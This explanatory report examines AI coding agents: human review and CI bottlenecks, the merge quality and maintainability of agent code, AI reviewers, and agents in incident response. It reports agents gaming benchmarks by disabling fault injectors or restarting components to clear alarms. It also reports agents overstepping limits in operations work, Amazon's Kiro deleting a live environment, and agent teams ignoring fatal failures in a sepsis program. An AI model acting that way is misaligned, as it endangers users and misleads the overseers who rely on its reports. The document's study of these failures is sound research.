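$$Q = \min\left(C,\ \frac{H}{h\,(1-a)}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of pull requests written per day, $H$ is the hours of human review available, $h$ is the hours each review takes, and $a$ is the share of pull requests that the team merges without human review. With $C = 50$, $H = 24$, $h = 2$ and $a = 0$, the team ships 12 pull requests per day. Making the developers ten times as fast instead of five would change only $C$, so the team would still ship 12.

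The formula contains three ways to raise the limit:

| Situation | Shipped per day |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 |
| Coding five times as fast | 12 |
| Coding five times as fast, and each review takes one hour | 24 |
| Coding five times as fast, and developers help to review | 29 |
| Coding five times as fast, and 60% of changes skip human review | 30 |

Reviews take less time when changes are small and well explained, or when an automatic check has already covered most of what the reviewer would look for. For example, if a port must match the old program's output byte for byte, the check can compare the two outputs.

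The most obvious remedy is to have developers review code too, since AI has freed most of their time. Writing a pull request used to take a developer eight hours and now takes 1.6. Reviewing it takes another two, for a total of 3.6. The thirteen people have 104 working hours a day, enough for about 29 pull requests. But they would spend more than half of those hours reading code, and not every developer knows the system well enough to judge a change. The company that doubled its pull requests recruited more reviewers, but not nearly enough to keep up.

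That company relied more on the third way, letting changes through without human review, and by April 2026 about a third of its pull requests had none. In the example, skipping human review for a third of changes would raise output from 12 to 18, and review would stop limiting output only when about three-quarters of changes skipped it. How much human review a team can safely skip depends on how good automated reviewers are and how much damage a mistake would do. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

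For a throwaway research script, $a$ can be 1. No one else depends on the code, so the researcher can run it without a colleague's approval, and review no longer limits her. She can use the full fivefold speedup until something else does, such as waiting for a training run or working out what the result means. Changes to shared research infrastructure still need review.

### When the tests can't keep up

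Like human review, continuous integration (CI) limits how much software companies can ship, because every pull request has to pass through it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, from September 2026, reports that the number of jobs in the company's CI system grew 25-fold in six months.

Running every test on every change to a large codebase would take far too long, so Anthropic uses a program to select the tests that a change could affect and skip the rest. A change to how ChatGPT stores ratings, for instance, would trigger the tests for ratings but not those for passwords. *CI is changing* (Galbraith, 2026) explains that the selection program could not keep up with the new volume of jobs, so the system often reran tests unnecessarily. Each unnecessary test occupies a machine that another change may need, so slow selection makes an overload worse. Anthropic patched the program three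 times before finding a solution that lasted.

The load can rise much faster than the amount of code, because agents add tests as well as changes. As an illustration, if a company makes seven times as many changes and each one triggers three and a half times as many jobs, the total number of jobs rises about 25-fold. A second company, Linear, which makes project-planning software, has reported this kind of growth in its tests. Its *AI coding has made CI a bottleneck* describes test suites that almost quadrupled in size between January and September 2026. Linear halved the machine time per test and cut the wait for each pull request from more than six minutes to just over five. Even so, running all the tests once would take nearly twice as much machine time as in January.

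#### Replacing Git in five months

Besides choosing tests, Anthropic had trouble with source control, the system that stores code and its history. In October, Anthropic (2026) named it as the company's biggest development bottleneck. Each job needs a copy of the code, and the company had used Git, as most programmers do. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the requirements Git had to meet. A compressed copy of the codebase is over 25 gigabytes, and continuous integration makes about 25 million copies a day. Transferring every copy in full would mean moving more than 600 million gigabytes of data daily.

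Anthropic replaced Git with its own system, Scion, and built a new code review tool, Antique. A team of seven built Scion and finished moving the codebase to it within five months. Anthropic attributes both the overload and the speed of the replacement to Claude's ability to write code. Seven people with coding agents could remove this limit because it came from software and machines, but a similar project would not let a person read code several times faster.

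Anthropic reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September, a twelvefold rise. The September figure looks like a peak. Willison describes the company's chart as showing 30,401 merges on September 9, but about 17,000 a day earlier that month. Even 17,000 is about seven times the May figure, a far larger rise than any in the studies of other companies.

Spending ten minutes reviewing each of 17,000 changes a day would take about 350 people working full time. Unless Anthropic has that many reviewers, most of its changes must get either a very quick look or an automated review. Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as "practically infinite" and has found that removing any bottleneck immediately leads to more code. Some of that code is probably for work that nobody used to think was worth a person's time, so the number of merges could keep growing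 much faster than the number of finished features.

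## Does agent-written code hold up under review and after merging?

Agents often write code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge. Merged agent-written code has lasted about as well as human-written code by the few measures available, but those cover only the first three months after merging.

### What tests miss

Tests check what code does when it runs. A reviewer also asks whether a change fits the rest of the codebase and whether the next person can build on it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes an example from a C++ project, where the task was to write one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error stream. Users see the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a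 file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will be saved.

Agents also duplicate existing code. In one task from METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The human author had counted the characters with a function from the same library. The agent wrote its own code for counting them, so a developer who fixed a bug in one version might overlook the other. The agent also added a check for a count of zero right after a line that adds one to the count, so the check can never apply.

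Other requirements are missing from both the tests and the request. Suppose a company has promised that deleted conversations disappear from all its systems within 30 days. An agent speeds up the ratings feature by keeping a second copy of recent ratings. The copy breaks the promise, but every test passes because the tests were written before the copy existed.

METR measured how often such problems occur. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, Claude's code passed all the tests the human author had written for the same change. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged without changes.

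Only four of the 15 passed the human author's tests. All four included too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong even though it passed the author's tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get each of the four ready to merge, about a third of the time the original work took. Most of these faults wouldn't matter in a throwaway research script.

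### What maintainers would merge

The 2025 study was small, and METR's staff did the judging themselves. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 pull requests for their own projects. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5) wrote the pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then grades its fix with tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

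METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect strictness or taste. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

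Maintainers rejected code for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code to not solving the problem. Newer models' mistakes were less serious. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality. Maintainers' acceptance seemed to rise about ten points a year more slowly than test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only the best model at each time.

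The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas a human contributor would usually revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that every passing pull request in the 2025 study shared.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a benchmark that reuses them may reject a different but equally good solution. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at fixes the tests had rejected for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of those issues.

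Even a merged change may not do what its author claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged fixes that agents wrote to improve a program's performance. Eighteen brought a real gain, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the added tests also pass on the old code. A test that checks only the program's output should pass on both versions, since a speedup shouldn't change the output, but it gives the reviewer no evidence that the program got faster. Reviewers rarely asked for performance measurements.

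#### Newer models on harder standards

FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the warning task, tries to grade code as a maintainer would. Lu and colleagues built it at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults should block a merge. An agent's tests must fail when run on the original, broken code, a check that would expose tests like those in the 17 performance fixes. Other checks limit which files a change may touch, and a language model judges style. A solution with any blocking fault scores zero, and others score by how many of the remaining criteria they meet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition also gives a zero to agents that look up the solution online.

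In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Under the stricter criteria, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon trailed Opus 5.5 by 17 and 19 points, up from about seven on the previous version. Cognition concludes that models still have trouble with unstated constraints and with the long-term consequences of a change.

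*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports somewhat higher scores on another set of 100 tasks: 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The median request is 148 words, while the median solution changes 471 lines, so agents have to work out a lot for themselves. The agents were also inconsistent. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts.

Neither score estimates how much everyday agent code is fit to merge, because both benchmarks favor hard tasks and give partial credit. The benchmarks also lack a human score for comparison. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human-written fixes that projects had already merged, so a skilled person might also score well below 100%.

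### Building on an agent's code

Reviewers can only predict whether code will be easy to change. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this by having agents make the next change. They started with benchmark tasks that each require a change to a real program. Before giving an agent a task, they deleted the contents of functions the task involved and had the agent rewrite them. The rewritten code had to pass the tests that the original passed.

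This produced two versions of the same program, one with the functions people had written and one with the agent's. The same model then attempted the original task on each version, and the benchmark's tests checked the results. Only the author of the starting code differed, so a difference in success shows which version was easier for that model to build on.

Four benchmarks supplied the tasks, 406 of which worked for all four models. Converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, the results were:

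| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 | 191 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 |

On average, the models solved about 22 fewer tasks when they built on their own code, a drop of 5.5 percentage points. The study's headline figure of 13.1 points is the largest drop for any single model on any single benchmark. The drop averaged about four points for bug fixes and eight for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Each model had only one try per task, so part of the variation is luck.

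GPT-5 showed no overall loss, although METR had found its code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. Maintainers may dislike code for reasons that don't make it hard for an agent to extend.

Patel and colleagues looked for the cause in the tasks where a model succeeded on only one of the two versions. Standard measures of the length and complexity of the agent's starting code did not predict which version the model succeeded on. But when the agent had changed how the code handled errors and bad input, the odds that the model succeeded only on the human version were 1.83 times as high.

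Suppose the human version of a function stops with an error when a rating has no conversation attached, and the agent's version returns an empty value. No existing test includes such a rating, so both versions pass. Months later, someone writes a report that relies on the error to skip ratings without a conversation. With the agent's version, the report includes them.

Error handling is only a small part of the explanation, though. A language model examined failures on agent code with altered error handling and could trace only about a fifth of them to the alteration. The experiment may also favor human code, because the projects' developers wrote the tests for the later change with the human version in mind. An agent's error handling could fail those tests without being worse. But in production software, even a harmless difference can cause problems once other code relies on the old behavior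 (Hyrum's Law).

The study covers only two steps, so it can't show whether the losses grow over dozens of changes. It also doesn't show how well people do when they build on agent code.

### Ninety days after merging

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 from five agents and 4,027 from people. Kraishan tracked the merged ones for 90 days.

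| Author | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |

Projects reverted changes by Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin somewhat more often. The revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. The combined rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, clearly lower than the human rate, but only because Codex made three-quarters of the agent changes in the comparison.

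The agents may differ because of the code they write or the work people give them. Someone might give Codex small, well-defined jobs and Devin the awkward ones. Review also filters the agents' work to different degrees. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, which probably means that much of Copilot's weaker code was never merged and so could not be reverted.

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate security flaws, such as passwords written into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were far larger than the others, so they had more chances to contain such a pattern. The search could not confirm that any of the code was open to attack.

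The third measure was later editing. Kraishan counted the commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file in the next 90 days and divided them by the size of the pull request. This ratio was about a tenth as high for Claude Code as for people. But Claude Code's median pull request was almost ten times as long as a person's, so dividing by length could account for nearly all of the difference. Before the division, Claude Code's files received only negligibly fewer later commits than people's. The safest reading is that agents' code did not need noticeably more follow-up work than people's.

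#### What the counts leave out

A revert shows that somebody noticed a problem, undid the whole change and labeled that as a revert. The count misses faults that developers repair with a new change or by quietly rewriting the code, as well as faults that nobody has noticed, such as ratings attached to the wrong conversations. It may also include reverts unrelated to the original pull request, because Kraishan's method looks for revert messages among all later changes to the same file.

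Some damage takes longer than 90 days to appear. A duplicated function causes no trouble until someone needs to change both copies, and an awkward design may cause none until the team needs a feature that the design can't accommodate. By then other code may depend on the change, so the team can't simply revert it. Code that gets few later edits may be sound, but it may also be unused, or developers may avoid changing it because they don't understand it.

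### Parity at Anthropic

By June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was roughly as good as their own, though the company says staff don't fully agree on this. They thought it had still been worse than theirs in late 2025. Anthropic defines quality as whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it, which is what Patel and colleagues tried to measure. The company expected Claude's code to be better than its engineers' within the year.

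These opinions are consistent with the studies. The newest Claude model in METR's 2026 comparison and in Patel and colleagues' experiment was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from the period when Anthropic's staff also thought Claude's code was worse. Kraishan's agents were older still, and projects kept most of their merged code. Claude may well have caught up since then, but Anthropic's evidence for this is opinion. Claude also now writes most of the new code in Anthropic's codebase, so the engineers there increasingly judge Claude's code by Claude's own conventions. METR similarly notes that review standards in open-source projects may shift as agents write more of the code.

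A better test would be to repeat METR's blind review at Anthropic, using recent code changes by Claude and by people. This would require enough changes written by hand, which are becoming scarce.

### AI as the reviewer

If human reviewers can't keep up with agents, companies will want AI to do more of the reviewing. In open-source projects, people review most agent-written changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the usual share for people's pull requests. But at the company that tried to double its output, human review became less common.

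Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse with small changes in method. For example, the developer who started an agent often approves its work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that approval counts as independent, and less if it doesn't.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects across three periods: before the project used AI reviewers, while it used language models that only commented on code, and after it adopted agents that can also search the codebase and run tools. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand lines of code. In projects that switched quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. Projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models did not get faster.

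Faster decisions could come from better tools or from less care. Zhong and colleagues looked for "review smells", warning signs such as very large changes or missing explanations, rather than counting missed bugs. They found at least one smell in 69–76% of reviews done only by people and in 78–94% of reviews that involved AI.

Most of the increase came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Among people, this can mean that two colleagues approve each other's work without careful review. But an AI reviewer that a project runs on every change meets the definition automatically, so the higher rate is weak evidence that AI reviewers miss more bugs.

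More worryingly, in at least three-quarters of reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents inspected the code and a person then added a single short comment. After an agent had summarized one bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix. Without reproducing the bug, the reviewer couldn't see whether it was gone, so the decision depended mostly on the agent.

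#### A third of past incident bugs

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Engineers and the checks in place at the time had missed these bugs.

Anthropic's test included only bugs that had passed human review and caused incidents, so it doesn't show what would happen if the AI reviewer replaced people. Suppose engineers propose 100 changes with serious bugs, and human reviewers stop 90 of them. The other 10 cause incidents, and the AI would have caught about three of those. It might also catch nearly all of the 90, since they are probably easier to spot, and then it could take over most of the reviewing. But if it caught only 60 of the 90, replacing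 people would let about 37 bugs through instead of 10.

The one-third figure doesn't account for false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. If most warnings are wrong, engineers lose time checking them and may stop reading them carefully. Automated review also missed the bug that made Claude Code keep deleting its earlier reasoning in April 2026.

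A coding agent and a reviewing agent based on the same model may also overlook the same problems. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that would make a reviewer less reliable.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Adding agents doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder.

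The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together. One was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and the other was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to catch 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

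$$\frac{27 \times 4000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1445$$

dollars. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving patients, since the instructions described every missed case as fatal.

With the three most capable models, teams caught a much smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. Teams trailed by only about one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1.

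Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished program for dangerous failures. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Keeping to an assigned part is usually good behavior, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

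Code review did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers for each coder, coders who reviewed each other's work, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the complete system, but most teams still did worse than a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

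The sepsis task is an unusual test of engineering, because a program that misses many patients may reflect a choice to save money rather than a mistake. Results also varied between tasks, with Mythos Preview showing the largest gap between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the team on a different task.

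The Bun port also divided its work among many agents, but there the test suite ran the complete program and Sumner watched for problems.

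## Can AI keep a live service running?

AI agents can often find the cause of an incident within minutes, and they repair some faults without help. They are worse at checking that a service has recovered and at handling several faults at once. These tasks are part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the branch of software engineering that keeps live systems running.

### From the first alarm to the post-mortem

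Suppose the service that stores a chatbot's ratings starts failing at 2 a.m., twenty minutes after a release. An on-call engineer or an agent first has to detect the problem using telemetry, the data a running system sends out. Telemetry includes metrics such as the error rate, logs of individual events, and traces of a request's path through several services. An agent can watch all of these continuously. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) announces an incident agent from Cognition and describes a customer whose agent opened an incident long before the ordinary alarms went off.

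Telemetry doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes a bug on Claude's website that affected paying customers. They would begin typing, and a second later their subscription details would load and erase the text. The servers probably recorded no error. Anthropic fixed the bug three days after Orosz complained about it in public.

The next step is to limit the damage, often before anyone knows the cause. Engineers roll back the latest release, switch off the failing feature or send traffic to healthy machines. An agent needs permission to do these things and a record of recent changes to know what to undo. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of serious incidents. So it is reasonable to suspect the 1:40 release first,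 and undoing it does little harm even if the cause lies elsewhere.

An agent that is allowed to act can also do harm. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work overstepped a limit in 56% to 68% of runs.

Once the damage is contained, someone has to list possible causes and then test them. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) describes how the software company Atlassian automates the first step, with a system that combines telemetry with a map of the company's services to rank the likely causes of a failure. Those causes still have to be tested. To do that safely, an agent needs a copy of the system, or a single server, where it can change one thing and see whether the fault goes away.

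The repair has to keep working after the next restart, and someone has to clean up what the fault left behind, such as ratings stored twice. The team then tries to prevent a repeat by adding a test or an alarm and writing a post-mortem. An agent can draft the test, alarm or post-mortem, but the team has to decide how much work the risk justifies.

### Two investigations that went well

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, lets an AI agent investigate incidents but leaves the decision to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday because responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls,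 so those calls can't break anything, and the team can restrict the rest.

The agent very quickly narrowed the search to two possible causes, a bug or a capacity problem. But these call for different responses, and the engineer still had to choose between them.

Claude went further in its two-hour diagnosis of Anthropic's crashing training jobs, because it tested its guesses by changing one setting at a time and then reproducing the crash. Such experiments can separate a cause from a coincidence, which reading logs often can't. The jobs were research infrastructure with no outside users, and they were already crashing, so a wrong guess could do little harm. On a live service, the same experiments could disconnect customers.

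### Mistaking correlation for cause

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives a more cautious account of using Claude in incidents. He describes AI as superhuman at observing logs and traces, but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation when it looks for a root cause. Anthropic sells Claude, so he has little reason to understate its abilities.

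A retry storm shows how easily an agent can confuse cause and effect. Suppose the ratings service slows down for a moment and some requests time out. The apps that sent them try again, which slows the service further and causes more timeouts. Traffic and errors rise together on the dashboard. An agent might conclude that a rush of users caused the errors, when most of the traffic is retries of failed requests.

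Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, include a failure of this kind among 90 simulated problems for agents. The application receives 3,000 requests a second and retries each one up to 30 times. If every attempt fails, that makes

$$3000 \times (1 + 30) = 93{,}000$$

attempts for every second of normal traffic. The overload continues after the brief shortage of computing power that set it off. To explain it, an agent has to connect the retry settings with the limited capacity, and no agent found both parts of the cause in any failure of this type.

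When a disk occasionally failed to return data, all the agents wrongly blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested examining the disk. When Clark and colleagues added harmless disturbances, such as a component that crashed and recovered, every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when they had already seen evidence of the real cause.

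An agent can sometimes repair a service without understanding what went wrong. Agents fixed 22% to 62% of the failures they misdiagnosed, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were disturbances. Some recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. Such repairs help during an outage, but they don't tell the team how to prevent another one.

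### Scores on simulated incidents

The best agent in Clark and colleagues' test, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the failures without added disturbances. It scored only 28.2% on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Adding disturbances should have made those 13 problems harder, but its score on them rose to 48.7%, so luck probably matters a lot with so few problems.

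Newer agents do better on at least part of the benchmark. In October 2026 Cognition, which sells the agent Devin Oncall, reported that it scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, a selection of 21 faults. Cognition also said the agent handled half the incidents at one customer, AngelList, from start to finish, but didn't say how serious those incidents were.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests only diagnosis, using 59 incidents based on IBM's ITBench. Agents receive a recording of each incident's telemetry and must name the faulty components. An agent that misses any real cause gets zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its named components that were real causes, so naming the only real cause and one harmless component earns 50%. The best score rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the current leaderboard at Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA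 Benchmark*. Longer investigations did not help, because models that kept looking tended to blame additional symptoms. In May, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%.

#### Knowing when the repair is finished

Incident-Arena tests repair more strictly than most benchmarks. Fu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks around three realistic applications, including an online shop. After the agent reports that it has finished, new traffic runs for three minutes while programs check speed and errors. Other checks restart the affected service or trigger the fault again, and confirm that the agent has not deleted data or changed anything it was told to leave alone. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

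Agents often found the right repair but still failed the task. They had an hour and typically took their first correct action within about three minutes. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of requests was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting again after getting it right.

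Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost. Simple software that keeps an incident open until the error rate has stayed normal for several minutes might help more.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA | Name the causes from recorded data | 56.2% |
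| SREGym | Diagnose and repair a simulated failure | 60.7% |
| SREGym-Lite | The same, for 21 selected faults | 100% |
| Incident-Arena | Make a safe repair that lasts | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | Handle about 60 overlapping faults | 41.3 points out of 100 |

Most of these scores have no human result to compare against, so it is hard to say whether 64% is good. Fu and colleagues cite one exception, DBA-Bench, which covers only database problems. Database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

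### How a simulated fault differs from a live one

Researchers who simulate a fault know its cause because they chose it, but they also need to create a real defect and not just its symptoms. If a tool drops network messages, the only true repair is to turn off the tool. Clark and colleagues point out that in two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and the original ITBench, agents could find the program injecting the fault and disable it. An agent could also "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting components, which clears the alarm but leaves the defect in place.

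Recordings avoid such tricks, but they don't let agents test a guess by changing the system. OpenRCA, an influential benchmark, has 335 recorded cases. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), OpenRCA is realistically difficult because it doesn't tell agents when the fault began or give them a period known to be normal.

A correct answer on a recording may also be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, found many correct answers without adequate evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) checks for this in each of its 754 cases by comparing the agent's investigation with a map of the evidence it should gather. Fu and colleagues report that agents on that benchmark named the right cause 76% of the time but had complete evidence only 38% of the time. An engineer who receives a diagnosis doesn't already know the right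 cause, so she needs the evidence to decide whether to act on it.

Most benchmarks also present one incident at a time and tell the agent that something is wrong. In SRE-Marathon, about 60 faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at once, and the agent has to detect them from a stream of alarms. Some faults come from code changes that passed the service's own tests. For each fault, the agent earns a third of the points for grouping the alarms correctly, a third for finding the cause and a third for repairing it, so it could score 66.7 without repairing anything.

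The best method scored 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A set of fixed rules with no AI model came second with 33.5. Tian and colleagues tested only two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, so stronger models might do much better. The schedule is also harsher than a normal hour of operations, because each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes and agents had less than two minutes per run. People might not repair many faults at that pace either. But the pace doesn't fully explain the poor results. With Kimi K2.5, several methods left users with worse service than doing nothing would have.

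### Amazon's outages and its sign-off rule

Agents with permission to change live systems have already caused outages. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the AI agent Kiro make changes to a tool customers use to calculate costs. According to the Financial Times report quoted by Orosz, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the cost tool was down for 13 hours.

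Orosz blames the engineers, because someone must have given the agent permission to delete a live system. He also says this kind of outage hadn't happened before. Both points can be right, because narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent that may choose a drastic solution no engineer would expect.

A second group of outages affected Amazon's online store. In March 2026, a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among several factors. It also said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Clark and colleagues cite a Business Insider headline that attributes only one of the outages to AI, so the note is weak evidence that AI caused the whole trend.

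The rule makes sense if less experienced engineers trust AI too readily. One Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". But the rule sends more work to senior reviewers, who are already short of time and may read less carefully as a result.

### What a count of AI-linked outages leaves out

Several surveys suggest that such incidents are common. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop critical software with complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a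 wrong diagnosis.

Other vendors' surveys give similar results. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports on a March 2026 survey of 500 people in the United States, a quarter of whom said AI-written code had caused a complete outage. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of respondents reported more incidents once AI-generated code shipped, although most rated it higher than human-written code at review. These companies all sell products that help with faulty code, but a bigger problem is that the share of respondents reporting "at least one" incident depends on how much AI their companies use as well as how often it makes mistakes.

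Suppose a company has $n$ incidents in six months, each from a faulty change, and AI wrote a share $p$ of all changes. If AI's changes are exactly as reliable as people's, the chance that at least one incident involves AI is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a company has ten incidents and AI writes 15% of its changes, the chance that at least one incident is linked to AI is 80%, even if AI's changes are no riskier than people's. That is almost the same as Undo's result. If AI wrote 80% of the changes, an AI-linked incident would be almost certain. A fair comparison would count incidents per change for AI and for people, on work of similar size and risk.

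#### The Microsoft outage

Large outages also happen without AI. On November 12, 2026, customers around the world lost access to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services, and the disruption lasted about 24 hours. Microsoft insists that AI did not cause it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

*Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the company traced the outage to a hidden bug in a software change it began releasing in July. The bug caused no trouble for more than three months. Then traffic rose while fewer servers than usual were available, and at the worst point over 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) adds that the cause was "lock contention", in which parts of a program delay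 each other while waiting to use the same resource. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

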